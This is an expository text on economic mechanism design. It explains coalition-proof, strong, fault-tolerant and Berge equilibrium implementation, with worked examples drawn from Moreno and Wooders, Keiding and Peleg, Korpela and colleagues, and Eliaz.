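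Moreno and Wooders prove that coalition-proof equilibrium can be defined equivalently in terms of deviations. Any deviation by a single player is self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the coalition has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits everyone in that smaller group. A profile is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. This definition is easier to use when checking a mechanism.

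### The three-agent example passes the test

Suppose the true state is S and all three agents report S and a in the canonical mechanism. No agent can gain alone. For every larger coalition, b is the only outcome that all members prefer to a:

| Coalition | Outcome they would aim for | Who would break the plan | What he would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | b | Agent 2 | d |
| Agents 1 and 3 | b | Agent 3 | c |
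| Agents 2 and 3 | b | Agent 2 | d |
| All three | b | Agent 2 | d |

The coalitions can produce b with many different messages, but none of these plans is safe from a further deviation. In any plan that includes agent 2, at least one of agents 1 and 3 must report something other than S and a, because if both reported S and a, agent 2 could obtain only a or c. If both report T and b, the designer grants agent 2 any request, including d. Otherwise, agent 2 can obtain d by entering a contest, naming d and choosing a winning number.

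That leaves agents 1 and 3, while agent 2 still reports S and a. If agent 1 also reported S and a, agent 3 could obtain only a or d. The two can therefore reach b only if agent 1 reports something else, but then agent 3 can win a contest and take c. The truthful consensus is therefore coalition-proof.

In state T, the truthful consensus leads to b. Agents 1 and 2 rank b first, so neither would join a deviation, and agent 3 cannot obtain c alone. This consensus is a strong equilibrium and therefore coalition-proof.

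The mechanism also has no coalition-proof equilibrium with a wrong outcome, because every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium and all of the mechanism's Nash equilibria lead to the prescribed outcome. Therefore, if the agents do not randomize, the canonical mechanism implements f in both Nash and coalition-proof equilibrium, although no mechanism implements f in strong equilibrium.

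This result can fail if the designer uses a modulo game and agents randomize. Suppose that in state S, agent 1 values b at 10, a at 4 and d at 0. Agent 3 reports S, a and the number 1. Agents 1 and 2 also report S, but agent 1 names b, agent 2 names d, and each picks a number from 1 to 3 at random. The outcomes a, b and d are then equally likely. Agent 1 expects about 4.7 instead of 4, and agent 2 gains because he prefers both b and d to a. Neither can improve his chance of winning by changing his number, and if either returned to his original report, the outcome would be a. The plan is therefore self-enforcing, so the truthful consensus is no longer coalition-proof. In an integer game, the plan would not be self-enforcing because each of them would want to name a larger number.

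### When the canonical mechanism withstands coalitions

The same reasoning shows how far the result extends beyond the example when all rankings are strict, the agents do not randomize, and the canonical mechanism implements f in Nash equilibrium.

A joint plan by all the agents can be self-enforcing only if it is a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium leads to the prescribed outcome, so such a plan cannot make anyone better off. The designer no longer needs to worry that everyone prefers the outcome prescribed for another state.

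Smaller groups can still upset the truthful consensus. Once a group has replaced the prescribed outcome with one that its members all prefer, any member can win a contest alone and take his favorite. The group's deviation is self-enforcing only if it already gives every member his favorite. Conversely, two agents who share a favorite can always obtain it together, and neither then has a reason to deviate again. So the truthful consensus is coalition-proof exactly when no two agents share a favorite other than the prescribed outcome.

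No veto power guarantees this with three agents but not with four. With three, it requires f to select any outcome that two of them rank first. With four, if agents 1 and 2 rank x first and agents 3 and 4 rank y first, at least one pair can always deviate to obtain its favorite outcome, so the mechanism has no coalition-proof equilibrium.

When people divide goods, each usually wants everything for himself, so no two have the same favorite division. In the earlier division of 90 among three agents, two agents could use the contest to get 45 each, but either could name a larger number and take all 90. Their agreement is therefore not self-enforcing, so the division of 30 each is coalition-proof.

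Some mechanisms without integer games also pass the test. Moreno and Wooders prove that if repeatedly discarding strictly dominated messages leaves a single profile, that profile is the only coalition-proof equilibrium. If a group plans to send any other messages, the member whose planned message would be discarded first has a better message against what the others plan to send, so he breaks the plan alone.

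This applies to the mechanism with 100 reports and two answers, based on Abreu and Matsushima's approach. The joint lie that avoids the mechanism's fines in state S is not self-enforcing, because agent 1 would do better to answer truthfully that he prefers a to c. If the designer accepts a small chance of error, she can therefore rely on this mechanism when the agents can talk but cannot sign contracts.

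### Implementing a function that is not monotonic

Nash and strong implementation both require Maskin monotonicity, but some social choice functions that violate it can be implemented in coalition-proof equilibrium. Coalition-proof implementation is therefore not simply an intermediate case between the other two.

Consider the Prisoners' Dilemma as a mechanism with two possible states. In state P, the payoffs are as before. In state Q, a lone defector gets 0.5 instead of 2, less than the 1 he gets from mutual cooperation. The designer wants mutual defection in P and mutual cooperation in Q.

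In P, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is coalition-proof. In Q, mutual defection and mutual cooperation are both Nash equilibria, but mutual cooperation is better for both players and is the only coalition-proof equilibrium. The game therefore implements the function in coalition-proof equilibrium.

Mutual defection has not fallen in either player's ranking from P to Q, since each player still prefers the same two outcomes to it, so monotonicity would require the designer to choose it in Q as well. The usual proof fails because a change in preferences can make a plan trustworthy without making its outcome newly attractive. Both players prefer cooperation to mutual defection in P and in Q, but they can trust each other to cooperate only in Q.

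### Which distributions of power are possible

Keiding and Peleg (2002), in *Representation of effectivity functions in coalition proof Nash equilibrium*, start from an effectivity function, which describes the power of each coalition, rather than from a particular rule. They ask when a designer can find a mechanism that gives coalitions exactly these powers and has a coalition-proof equilibrium for every combination of strict rankings. The answer is that the effectivity function must satisfy two conditions, which are also sufficient:

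- It is superadditive. If one coalition can confine the result to B and another coalition with no common members can confine it to C, together they can confine it to the outcomes in both sets.
- It is maximal. If a coalition cannot confine the result to B, the remaining agents can confine it to the outcomes outside B.

With three agents and three outcomes, majority power meets both conditions. Any two agents can impose any outcome, and no single agent can exclude any outcome. No mechanism that gives pairs this power has a strong equilibrium when the agents' rankings form a cycle, but by Keiding and Peleg's theorem, some such mechanism has a coalition-proof equilibrium even then.

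Their mechanism exploits disagreement within a coalition. If everyone names the same outcome as player 1, the designer carries it out. Otherwise, she uses the reported rankings and collective power of the players who disagree with him to rule out some outcomes. Player 1's message narrows the choices further, and the dissenter who names the largest number picks from what is left. In equilibrium, player 1's message leaves the dissenters with an outcome that one of them dislikes or, where possible, with two outcomes they disagree about. A dissenter who prefers the other outcome can then name a larger number, so the integer game helps to split pairs, whereas in the canonical mechanism it helps them escape a consensus.

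The theorem provides a necessary condition for implementation. If agents may hold any strict ranking, an implementable rule must have a maximal effectivity function. The rule that accepts every weakly Pareto optimal outcome fails this condition. Whatever a coalition reports, the agents outside it can rank any outcome first, and the rule must then accept that outcome. Neither the coalition nor the outsiders can exclude any outcome, so the effectivity function is not maximal and no mechanism implements the rule in coalition-proof equilibrium. The theorem does not establish whether a rule that meets the condition is implementable, because several rules can give coalitions the same power.

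Coalition-proof implementation has better prospects when preferences are more restricted. Keiding and Peleg report a result by Boylan for a lobbying model in which each agent's payoff rises continuously with the money he receives. In this model, a form of Maskin monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for coalition-proof implementation.

### Simultaneous vetoes

Kirneva and Núñez give a simple voting mechanism that avoids integer games and ensures that the agents cannot end up in a Nash equilibrium that a coalition would leave. If there are k outcomes, the designer distributes k − 1 vetoes among the voters, who use them simultaneously. She then picks one of the outcomes that nobody vetoed, each with equal probability.

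In one of their examples, three voters have one veto each, and there are four outcomes:

| | Ranking | Veto in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a, b, d, c | c |
| Voter 2 | c, a, d, b | b |
| Voter 3 | b, c, d, a | a |

The outcome is d, although every voter ranks it third. Two voters prefer a to d, but the other voter vetoes a, and the same is true of b and c.

This equilibrium need not be strong. Suppose voter 1 values b at 8, d at 1 and c at 0, while voter 2 values c at 8, d at 1 and b at 0. If both veto d, the designer draws b or c with equal probability, and each voter expects 4 instead of 1. But this joint deviation is not self-enforcing, because if voter 2 vetoes d, voter 1 can guarantee b by vetoing c.

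The general proof has the same two parts. In a Nash equilibrium, no two voters veto the same outcome, since one of them could use that veto to remove something else he dislikes. So exactly one outcome remains, and each voter vetoes only outcomes he finds worse. If a coalition's new plan leaves several outcomes, some member has wasted a veto and can gain by changing it. If the plan leads with certainty to another outcome, some member must have vetoed that outcome in the original equilibrium, so he likes it less than the original result and would not join. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore coalition-proof.

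The equilibrium outcomes are those that can result if the voters use their vetoes one at a time, in some order, each removing the worst remaining outcome in his ranking. The order can affect the result. If all three voters ranked d last without otherwise changing their rankings, one of them would have to use his veto on it. If voter 1 did, voters 2 and 3 would veto b and a, leaving c, which voter 1 likes least after d. Each voter would therefore prefer that someone else veto d.

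Kirneva and Núñez also prove that veto rights are unavoidable under their conditions. They assume that the mechanism has only coalition-proof Nash equilibria, each with a single Pareto-efficient outcome, though it may use lotteries outside equilibrium. For any division of the voters into two groups, the numbers of outcomes that the groups can veto must add up to k − 1. This condition is similar to maximality, but it is stated in terms of the number of outcomes. If there are more outcomes than voters, the mechanism must also use lotteries.

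This is compatible with Keiding and Peleg's result on majority power, where no individual has a veto. Their mechanism must have a coalition-proof equilibrium in every state, but it may also have Nash equilibria that a coalition would deviate from.

### Deviators may conspire only with each other

The definition of a self-enforcing deviation is asymmetric. Members of the deviating coalition may betray one another, but they may not form a new alliance with someone outside it. A game by Einy and Peleg, which Moreno and Wooders discuss, shows why this matters. Each of three players effectively chooses one of the others as a partner. If two choose each other, they receive the following payoffs:

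| Partners | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If no two players choose each other, all receive nothing. Suppose players 1 and 2 are partners, and player 3 has chosen player 1. Players 2 and 3 can both gain by choosing each other. Player 2 then has the highest possible payoff, and player 3 cannot gain by deviating alone because player 1 has chosen player 2. The deviation is therefore self-enforcing and breaks up the original partnership.

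But player 1, who now has nothing, could offer player 3 a partnership that pays player 3 three instead of two. The partnership between players 2 and 3 is therefore just as vulnerable as the old one, but this threat does not count under the definition because player 1 was not part of the coalition that formed the partnership. It is hard to see why player 3 should be able to talk to player 2 but not to player 1. However, the recursion ends because each further deviation involves fewer players. If outsiders could join, the three players could keep changing partners forever.

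This objection does not affect the analysis of the canonical mechanism in state S, because every profitable plan has a member who would break it by acting alone. Moreno and Wooders note that Paul Milgrom and John Roberts call an equilibrium with this property strongly coalition-proof.

A different weakness is that a coalition-proof equilibrium may rely on weakly dominated messages. Shinohara (2020), in *A theory of coalition-proofness and its applications*, gives this example:

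| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **b** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The messages a and c form the coalition-proof equilibrium, but each is weakly dominated. For player 1, b is never worse than a and is sometimes better, and the same holds for d over c for player 2. Cautious players would choose b and d and get 2 each. A designer who expects agents both to talk and to avoid dominated messages would have to test for coalition-proofness and dominance separately.

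These concerns do not arise in some common games. Shinohara considers games in which each player cares about the others' choices only through an aggregate, such as total output or total contributions. A player responds to a higher aggregate by choosing less or the same, and a higher aggregate either never hurts anyone or never helps anyone. In these games, every Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof and uses only undominated messages. For example, firms might all gain by agreeing to produce less, but each would then want to produce more.

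### When no equilibrium exists

The partnership game has no coalition-proof equilibrium. Moreno and Wooders show that this is true even if a mediator can coordinate the players' choices with random recommendations. In any correlated equilibrium, the player with the lowest payoff expects at most 5/3. If this is player 1, he can get 2 by forming a partnership with player 3, who expects at most 2.6 in the equilibrium and would get 3 in the partnership. Player 1 would expect at most 5/3 if he then turned to player 2, so the deviation is self-enforcing. By symmetry, the same happens whichever player has the lowest payoff.

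A finite two-player game avoids this problem because, as Keiding and Peleg note, it has a coalition-proof equilibrium whenever it has a Nash equilibrium. With three or more players, the designer has to check that a coalition-proof equilibrium exists in every state.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist with three players, under a related notion of correlated play. They therefore look for the least unstable arrangement instead. A mediator draws a message profile m from a probability distribution, and a coalition C may replace its members' messages with m′. The distribution is chosen to make the following quantity as small as possible:

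the maximum, over all C and m′, of (1/|C|) Σ_{i∈C} E[uᵢ(m′_C, m_{−C}) − uᵢ(m)].

This is the largest average gain any coalition can expect from a deviation. In a finite game it always has a minimum, though that minimum may be above zero.

In the Prisoners' Dilemma with the original payoffs, if both players are certain to cooperate, one can gain 1 by defecting. If both are certain to defect, the pair can gain 1 each by cooperating. If the mediator recommends that both cooperate half the time and that both defect the other half, the largest average gain from deviating falls to 0.5, the lowest possible. But each player still gains by ignoring a recommendation to cooperate. The method measures the incentive to deviate without removing it, so it cannot replace equilibrium in the definition of full implementation.

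Averaging also treats the coalition's members as if they could compensate one another. If a deviation raises one member's payoff by 3 and lowers another's by 1, the average gain is 1, even though the second member would refuse to join without a payment.

Liu and colleagues prove that finding the least unstable distribution is NP-hard in large games with a compact description, even if only individuals can deviate. Their algorithm is practical when the players' interactions form a sparse, tree-like network. Its running time grows exponentially with the network's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from a tree, and under standard assumptions no algorithm can avoid such growth. Measuring a coalition's temptation by the smallest gain among its members, rather than the average gain, is closer to strong equilibrium. However, even an approximate solution is then NP-hard to find in games small enough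 for the average version to be easy.

### Correlated play changes the answer

Agents who can talk before a game may also agree to randomize together. Moreno and Wooders illustrate the difference this makes with a three-player version of matching pennies. If all three players choose the same side of a coin, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 lose a penny each and player 3 wins two.

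If players can randomize only independently, the game has no coalition-proof equilibrium. In one Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 choose heads and player 3 chooses tails, but the first two can switch to tails together. In another, all three choose at random, and players 1 and 2 each lose half a penny on average. They can reduce this loss to zero by both choosing heads.

If players 1 and 2 can coordinate their randomization, they can both choose heads half the time and both choose tails the other half, without revealing which to player 3. When player 3 also chooses at random, everyone's expected payoff is zero, and no coalition can gain.

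Correlation can also destroy an equilibrium. In another example, two firms decide whether to enter a market that can support only one. If only one enters, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both enter, each loses 2, and if neither enters, each gets 0. In one coalition-proof equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 1/2 and loses 1/2 on average.

The firms can do better by first announcing their intentions simultaneously, each announcing entry with probability 3/4. If exactly one announces entry, both keep to their announcements. Otherwise, each again enters with probability 1/2. This reduces the average loss to 5/16, and neither firm has a reason to deviate alone. A designer who checks a mechanism only against independent randomization may therefore miss a self-enforcing deviation, or conclude that no equilibrium exists when the agents could find one by talking.

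### What players did when they could talk

Moreno and Wooders (1998) tested this prediction with the matching-pennies game in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*. Each group had a Blue, a Red and a White player, who each chose a circle or a square. If all three choices matched, Blue and Red earned $7.50 each and White earned nothing. Otherwise, White earned $15 and the others nothing. Before choosing, the players had 15 minutes to exchange messages by computer, either with the whole group or privately with one other player. They remained anonymous and played only once, so they could not credibly offer side payments or punish a broken promise later.

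The table shows the choices in 69 plays:

| | White chose circle | White chose square |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Red both chose circle | 18 | 15 |
| Blue and Red both chose square | 13 | 13 |
| Blue and Red chose differently | 6 | 4 |

Blue and Red matched each other in 59 plays and won 31, or 45%. The coalition-proof correlated equilibrium predicts that they will win half the time. They would win a quarter of the time in the Nash equilibrium where everyone randomizes independently, and never in the other two Nash equilibria. White's choices were not significantly related to those of either other player, as one would expect if Blue and Red kept their plan secret.

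The coalition-proof equilibrium also predicts that Blue and Red will always match, but in ten plays they did not. The transcripts suggest that four of these failures came from last-minute proposals to change the plan, and three from a player not choosing the agreed figure. Moreno and Wooders therefore allowed for mistakes by assuming that each player sometimes picks a figure at random. With an estimated error rate of 16%, the coalition-proof equilibrium fits the data well, while even a mixture of the three Nash equilibria does not.

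Participants made fewer errors with experience. In five further sessions, they played three times with different partners. Blue and Red failed to match in two of the 20 first plays and one of the 40 later plays. Using all the data, Moreno and Wooders estimated error rates of 15% for first plays and 3% for later plays.

*Prevalence of Truthtelling and Implementation* (Bochet and Tumennasan, 2016) cites the experiment as evidence that agents who can talk will not stay in a Nash equilibrium that a coalition can upset, and uses this to justify strong equilibrium. But the experiment cannot show whether strong or coalition-proof equilibrium is the better prediction, because no coalition can gain by deviating from the correlated plan, even with a deviation that its members would later break. Blue and Red also had identical interests, so neither had a reason to betray the other. In state S of the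 three-agent example, agent 2 would have such a reason, and the experiment provides no evidence on whether agents 1 and 3 would foresee a betrayal.

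## When only some groups can deviate

Nash equilibrium assumes that no agents coordinate, while strong equilibrium assumes that any group can. Many settings lie in between. Legislators may agree on their votes within a party but not across parties, and two firms may belong to a trade association that a third has not joined. The designer then has to find out which coalitions can act, or choose them herself if she controls who may propose what.

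### A list of possible coalitions

Let 𝒦 be a list of the coalitions that can form, which always includes each agent alone. A message profile m is an equilibrium for this list in state θ if no listed coalition can change its messages so that all its members gain. This is Nash equilibrium if the list contains only single agents, and strong equilibrium if it contains every coalition. *Implementation with coalition formation* (Suh, 1996) fully characterizes implementation in this more general setting.

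Allowing more coalitions to deviate leaves fewer equilibria, which can help or hurt the designer. Maskin monotonicity is necessary whichever coalitions can deviate, for the same reason as under strong equilibrium. Dutta and Sen's condition for strong equilibrium also applies if the designer checks it only for the coalitions that can deviate.

In the three-agent example, no mechanism implements f if all three agents can deviate together, because they all prefer b to a in state S. If only single agents and pairs can deviate, the canonical mechanism with the integer game implements f after one change. If the winner of the integer game names b while any agent still reports S and a, the designer carries out a instead.

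Suppose the state is S and two agents deviate from the truthful consensus. The third still reports S and a, so the pair can reach only a, c or d. The only outcome that both members of any pair prefer to a is b, so they cannot both gain. In state T, every pair includes agent 1 or agent 2, who already has his favorite outcome, so the two cannot both gain there either.

The change creates no bad equilibria if the agents do not randomize. For example, suppose that in state T, agents 1 and 3 have used the contest to obtain c, while agent 2 still reports S and a. Agent 2 can withdraw his report, name a larger number and win b. The designer can therefore implement f if she is sure that the three agents will never all coordinate.

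If the designer does not know which groups can deviate together, she can look for a mechanism that doubly implements her rule in Nash and strong equilibrium. Whichever groups can deviate, every strong equilibrium is still an equilibrium, and every equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. The mechanism therefore produces the right outcomes in every case, which is Suh's motivation for double implementation.

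### Giving coalitions rights instead of messages

The designer can also specify directly which coalitions may replace one outcome with another. Korpela, Lombardi and Vartiainen (2020), in *Do coalitions matter in designing institutions?*, study these specifications, called codes of rights, building on work by Koray and Yildiz. They predict outcomes with a version of the core, in which an outcome is stable in a given state if no coalition has the right to replace it with an outcome that all the coalition's members prefer. A code implements a rule if, in every state, the stable outcomes are exactly those the rule accepts.

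When the designer grants a right to replace x, she knows the current outcome but not the state. The right must therefore be harmless in every state where the rule accepts x. The outcomes that coalition K may safely be allowed to choose instead are

Λ_K(x) = ⋂_{θ: x∈F(θ)} ⋃_{i∈K} Lᵢ(x, θ).

In each of those states, at least one member of K finds such an outcome no better than x and would refuse to move. Korpela and colleagues prove that a designer can implement F with a code of rights exactly when F accepts any outcome that all agents rank first, and the following holds for all states θ and θ′:

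if x ∈ F(θ) and Λ_K(x) ⊆ ⋃_{i∈K} Lᵢ(x, θ′) for every coalition K, then x ∈ F(θ′).

They call this second condition strong monotonicity, although it differs from the condition of the same name that deals with awkward outcomes. To implement the rule, the designer gives each coalition K the right to replace an accepted outcome x with anything in Λ_K(x). If the rule does not accept an outcome in any state, anyone may replace it with anything. The designer needs no integer game, and the result holds for two or more agents.

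If the designer wants different outcomes in different states, the current outcome identifies the state it was meant for. Rights for individuals are then enough, and the condition reduces to Maskin monotonicity. For the function in the three-agent example, they are the same options that the reward-or-punish rule gives a lone dissenter:

| Current outcome | Agent 1 may choose | Agent 2 may choose | Agent 3 may choose |
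|---|---|---|---|
| a | c, d | c | d |
| b | a, c, d | a, c, d | a, d |
| c or d | anything | anything | anything |

In state S, nobody can improve on a, but agent 2 would replace b with d. In state T, agent 1 would replace a with c, but nobody who dislikes b can improve on it. In either state, agent 1 would replace c or d with b. The only stable outcome is therefore a in S and b in T.

This code of rights implements a function that no mechanism can implement in strong equilibrium. In a mechanism, all the agents together can produce any outcome by sending the right messages, but under this code even all three together have no right to replace a with b. The designer must be able to enforce that restriction even in state S, where every agent would like her to ignore it.

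It is also unclear how the agents would reach a. In state S, agent 2 might replace b with d, then agent 1 might replace d with b, and so on. Korpela and colleagues therefore study a stricter version in which, for every unstable outcome, some coalition must be able and willing to replace it directly with a stable one. The function f fails this requirement because nobody wants to replace b with a in state S.

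### Rules that need coalition rights

Individual rights may not be enough if the rule accepts the same outcome in several states. Suppose three agents choose between a and b, and the designer wants the majority's choice. She cannot let agent 1 replace a with b on his own, because he might be the only one who prefers b. For the same reason, she cannot let any agent change either outcome alone. But if no one has any rights, both outcomes are always stable.

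Any two agents can safely have the right to switch between a and b. If a majority prefers a, at least one member of any pair prefers a and will refuse to replace it. If a majority prefers b, two agents will agree to replace a with b. Korpela and colleagues use this example to show that a designer can implement some rules with coalition rights but not with individual rights.

Koray and Yildiz had found that coalitions were unnecessary, but they allowed rights to depend on more than the current outcome. In the majority example, the designer could attach the names of two supposed supporters to each outcome and let either of them switch to the other outcome. Neither will switch if both support the current outcome, but at least one of them will if the majority prefers the other. The designer doesn't need a coalition here because the names record information about preferences that the outcome alone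 does not contain.

Korpela and colleagues argue that rights based only on the current outcome are more natural. In a marriage market, for instance, the possible changes depend on who is married to whom now, not on who was married to whom before. But this restriction can also rule out monotonic functions that designers could implement in other ways. In the next example, agent 2 always has the ranking d, b, c, a:

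| State | Agent 1's ranking | Prescribed outcome |
|---|---|---|
| P | c, d, a, b | a |
| Q | b, d, a, c | a |
| R | d, b, c, a | d |

If the state is R, agent 1 could expose a false report of P by asking for b, or a false report of Q by asking for c. But a code of rights cannot distinguish P from Q when the current outcome is a. Giving agent 1 the right to choose b would make a unstable in Q, and giving him the right to choose c would make it unstable in P. He cannot have the right to choose d either, because he prefers d to a in both P and Q. Since agent 2 prefers every other outcome to a, no coalition can have a right to replace a without making it unstable in P or Q. Therefore a also remains stable in R.

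### When indifferent agents go along

So far, a coalition has acted only if every member gains. *Implementation in strong core by codes of rights* (Lombardi, Savva and Zivanas, 2022) assumes instead that a coalition will act if at least one member gains and none loses. The outcomes from which no coalition would then deviate form the strong core, which is smaller than the ordinary core when agents are indifferent.

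Their characterization has the same structure as the earlier one, except that the set of outcomes to which K would not move from x replaces the union of lower contour sets. K would not move to an outcome if at least one member likes it less than x or if no member prefers it to x. The resulting condition and the requirement to accept any outcome that everyone ranks first are together necessary and sufficient.

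Maskin monotonicity is no longer necessary when only some groups can deviate. Suppose that in state P, agent 1 prefers a to b and agent 2 prefers b to a. In state Q, agent 1 is indifferent while agent 2 still prefers b. The designer wants to accept every outcome that nobody can improve on without harming someone else, which means both outcomes in P but only b in Q. This rule is not monotonic because it drops a in Q, even though agent 1 still likes a at least as much as b and agent 2's preference is unchanged. But the designer can implement it in the strong core by letting the two agents switch outcomes together. They will not switch in P, where either change would harm one of them. In Q they will replace a with b because agent 2 gains and agent 1 loses nothing.

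By contrast, Lombardi and colleagues show that the rule that accepts every weakly Pareto optimal outcome can be implemented in the ordinary core but, in general, not in the strong core. Which core to use depends on whether agents who neither gain nor lose will help others deviate. If all rankings are strict, the two cores give the same results.

### When the designer does not know who can cooperate

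Guo and Yannelis (2020), in *Robust Coalitional Implementation*, study a designer who does not know what the agents believe about one another's types (their private information). She may also not know which coalitions can form. If a coalition forms, its members share their information and deviate if all of them expect to gain.

If the designer does not know the list of coalitions, her mechanism must work for every list and all beliefs. It must have an equilibrium that yields the right outcomes and withstands deviations by every coalition. It must also yield no wrong outcome in any equilibrium that withstands individual deviations. Guo and Yannelis identify two necessary conditions.

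The first condition prevents profitable group lies. Whenever a coalition misreports its members' types, at least one member must not gain, whatever the types of the agents outside the coalition. The second condition ensures that an agent can expose any pattern of misreporting that leads to a wrong outcome. The reward for exposing it must be attractive to him whatever he believes about the others' types and reports, but no coalition that includes him may be able to profit from this reward when everyone outside the coalition is truthful.

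These conditions are also sufficient if the designer can always vary the reward slightly, which she usually can if agents like money and she can withhold it. She can often use money to keep a coalition from exploiting a whistle-blower's reward, by charging the other agents whenever someone claims it. The others then have no reason to help the claimant, unless he can compensate them.

A function can easily fail the first condition, as a public-good example shows. Two agents each value a unit of the good at 0, 0.5 or 1. The designer provides as many units as the sum of their reported values and charges each agent half the square of his report. Suppose both values are 0.5. If both agents report honestly, the designer provides one unit, and each agent pays 0.125 and has a payoff of 0.375. If both instead report 1, the designer provides two units, and each agent pays 0.5 and has a payoff of 0.5.

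No single agent gains by lying, whatever the other reports, but the two agents gain by lying together. No other mechanism for this function can avoid the problem, since the pair can always act as if both values were 1. If the only possible values are 0 and 1, asking the agents for their values implements the function whatever they believe and whether or not they can cooperate.

### How a known coalition can help

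In another example by Guo and Yannelis, the designer can implement a function only if the agents can cooperate. Two agents each have a low or a high type, and both benefit more from a public project if more of them have high types. The designer chooses no project, a medium one or a large one. Each agent's payoff, after paying his share, is as follows:

| Number of high types | No project | Medium project | Large project |
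|---|---|---|---|
| None | **0** | −1 | −4 |
| One | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 3 | **4** |

The designer wants the best project in each case, shown in bold, and so do both agents. It might seem enough to ask for their types, but beliefs can get in the way. Suppose the types have the following probabilities:

| | Agent 2 low | Agent 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 low** | 0.01% | 1% |
| **Agent 1 high** | 98.98% | 0.01% |

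Whatever his own type, each agent is at least 99% sure that the other's type is different. Suppose agent 1 always sends the message meant for his low type, and agent 2 always sends the message meant for his high type. The outcome is always the medium project, which each agent expects to be best. Each agent's message is the same whatever his type, so the other learns nothing from it. So neither agent gains by deviating alone, even though the project is too small when both types are high and should not go ahead when both are low.

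This argument applies to any mechanism, so the designer cannot implement the function for all beliefs if only individuals can deviate. If the agents can meet and share what they know, they will notice when both types are high and switch together to the messages that lead to the large project. More generally, whenever the outcome is not the best for their actual types, both gain by switching to honest reports. A mechanism that asks the agents for their types then implements the function whatever they believe.

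With complete information, Maskin monotonicity is necessary even if coalitions can form. Guo and Yannelis show that its counterpart with incomplete information, which requires a single whistle-blower, is not necessary when a coalition can blow the whistle instead. Two agents who pool their information may recognize a mistake that neither could see alone.

The result relies on coalition members telling one another the truth. Guo and Yannelis assume this to avoid modeling strategic behavior inside the coalition. The assumption is reasonable in the project example, where the agents' interests are identical, but less so when a member could gain by misleading his partners.

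### Agents who err instead of colluding

Several agents may also depart from an equilibrium without agreeing to. They may misunderstand the rules or pursue a goal that the designer does not know about. In *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002), up to k of the n agents are "faulty" and may send any messages. Neither the designer nor the other agents know which agents are faulty.

A message profile m is a k-fault-tolerant equilibrium in state θ if each agent's message remains best for him when up to k others depart from theirs in any way:

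uᵢ(h(mᵢ, m′₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(h(m′ᵢ, m′₋ᵢ), θ) for every agent i, every message m′ᵢ, and all messages m′₋ᵢ of the others of which at most k differ from those in m.

With k = 0, this is Nash equilibrium. With k = n − 1, each agent's message must be a best response to anything the others do. Eliaz also requires that if up to k agents depart from an equilibrium, the outcome is still one the rule selects. An SCF selects only one outcome, so these departures must not change it.

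Suppose k + 1 agents depart and the outcome becomes x. If any one of them had kept his original message, only k agents would have departed, and the outcome would have been f(θ). Since the other k might have been faulty, no member of the group can prefer x to f(θ).

This is a much stronger restriction than the one needed to prevent collusion. As before, O_K(m) is the set of outcomes that group K can reach while everyone else keeps his message. If K consists of k + 1 agents, the two requirements are:

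| Threat | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The members of K may collude | O_K(m) ⊆ ⋃_{i∈K} Lᵢ(f(θ), θ) |
| All but one member of K may err | O_K(m) ⊆ ⋂_{i∈K} Lᵢ(f(θ), θ) |

One unwilling member can stop a coalition that can act only if all its members agree. But if the other members can err without that member's consent, perhaps nobody in the group will have a reason to join them.

Monotonicity has to become stricter as well. If f prescribes different outcomes in θ and θ′, there must be an outcome x and a group of k + 1 agents such that nobody in the group prefers x to f(θ) in θ, but at least one does in θ′. With k = 0, this is Maskin monotonicity. Eliaz calls his version k-monotonicity and proves that, together with no veto power, it is sufficient if there are at least three agents and

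k < n/2 − 1.

The designer can therefore allow for one faulty agent out of five, or three out of ten. The bound ensures that k + 1 agents are a minority. With five agents and one possible fault, if two agents depart from the common report, the other three are still a majority. With four agents, two departures could split the reports evenly, and the designer could not tell which pair had departed. Doghmi and Ziad (2009) later showed that weaker versions of no veto power suffice when combined with variants of k-monotonicity and the requirement to accept any outcome that everyone ranks first.

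Such a mechanism also gives some protection against collusion. No group of k or fewer agents can change the equilibrium outcome of an SCF, and no group of k + 1 can change it to something that any member prefers, though larger groups may still gain.

But the mechanism gives agents less reason to abandon a false consensus. If k is at least 1, a single departure from an equilibrium message profile never changes the outcome, so it is a Nash equilibrium for all agents to send the messages meant for a different state. This equilibrium is not fault-tolerant, because some agent could gain by departing if k others also departed in a particular way. However, an agent who thinks the others are very unlikely to depart in that way by mistake has almost no incentive to depart.

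Gavan and Penta note that Eliaz's requirement is therefore not simply an addition to Nash implementation, as their own safety requirement is.

### Deviations by everyone except one agent

In a Berge equilibrium, groups deviate for somebody else's benefit. A message profile is an equilibrium if, for each agent i, all the others cannot reach an outcome that i prefers by changing their messages together while i keeps his. The outcomes they can reach must therefore lie in i's own lower contour set. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* uses this idea to model agents who help one another. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium, because each player chooses what is best for the other.

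The paper shows that every rule that can be implemented in Berge equilibrium can also be implemented in Nash equilibrium, even though agents who play Berge equilibrium might seem easier for a designer to work with. The two kinds of implementation are equivalent when there are two agents, because each can take over the other's role, but Berge implementation is more demanding when there are more than two.

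The kingmaker game implements the rule that accepts the favorites of agents 2 and 3 in Nash equilibrium, but no mechanism does so in Berge equilibrium. Suppose the rankings are as follows:

| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a, c, b |
| Agent 2 | a, b, c |
| Agent 3 | b, c, a |

The rule accepts a and b, so a mechanism would need a Berge equilibrium for each. Suppose agents 1 and 2 send their messages from the equilibrium that leads to b, while agent 3 sends his from the one that leads to a. While agent 1 sends this message, the others must not be able to give him anything better than b. He ranks b last, so the outcome must be b. By the same argument for agent 3, who ranks a last, the outcome must be a, and no outcome can meet both requirements.

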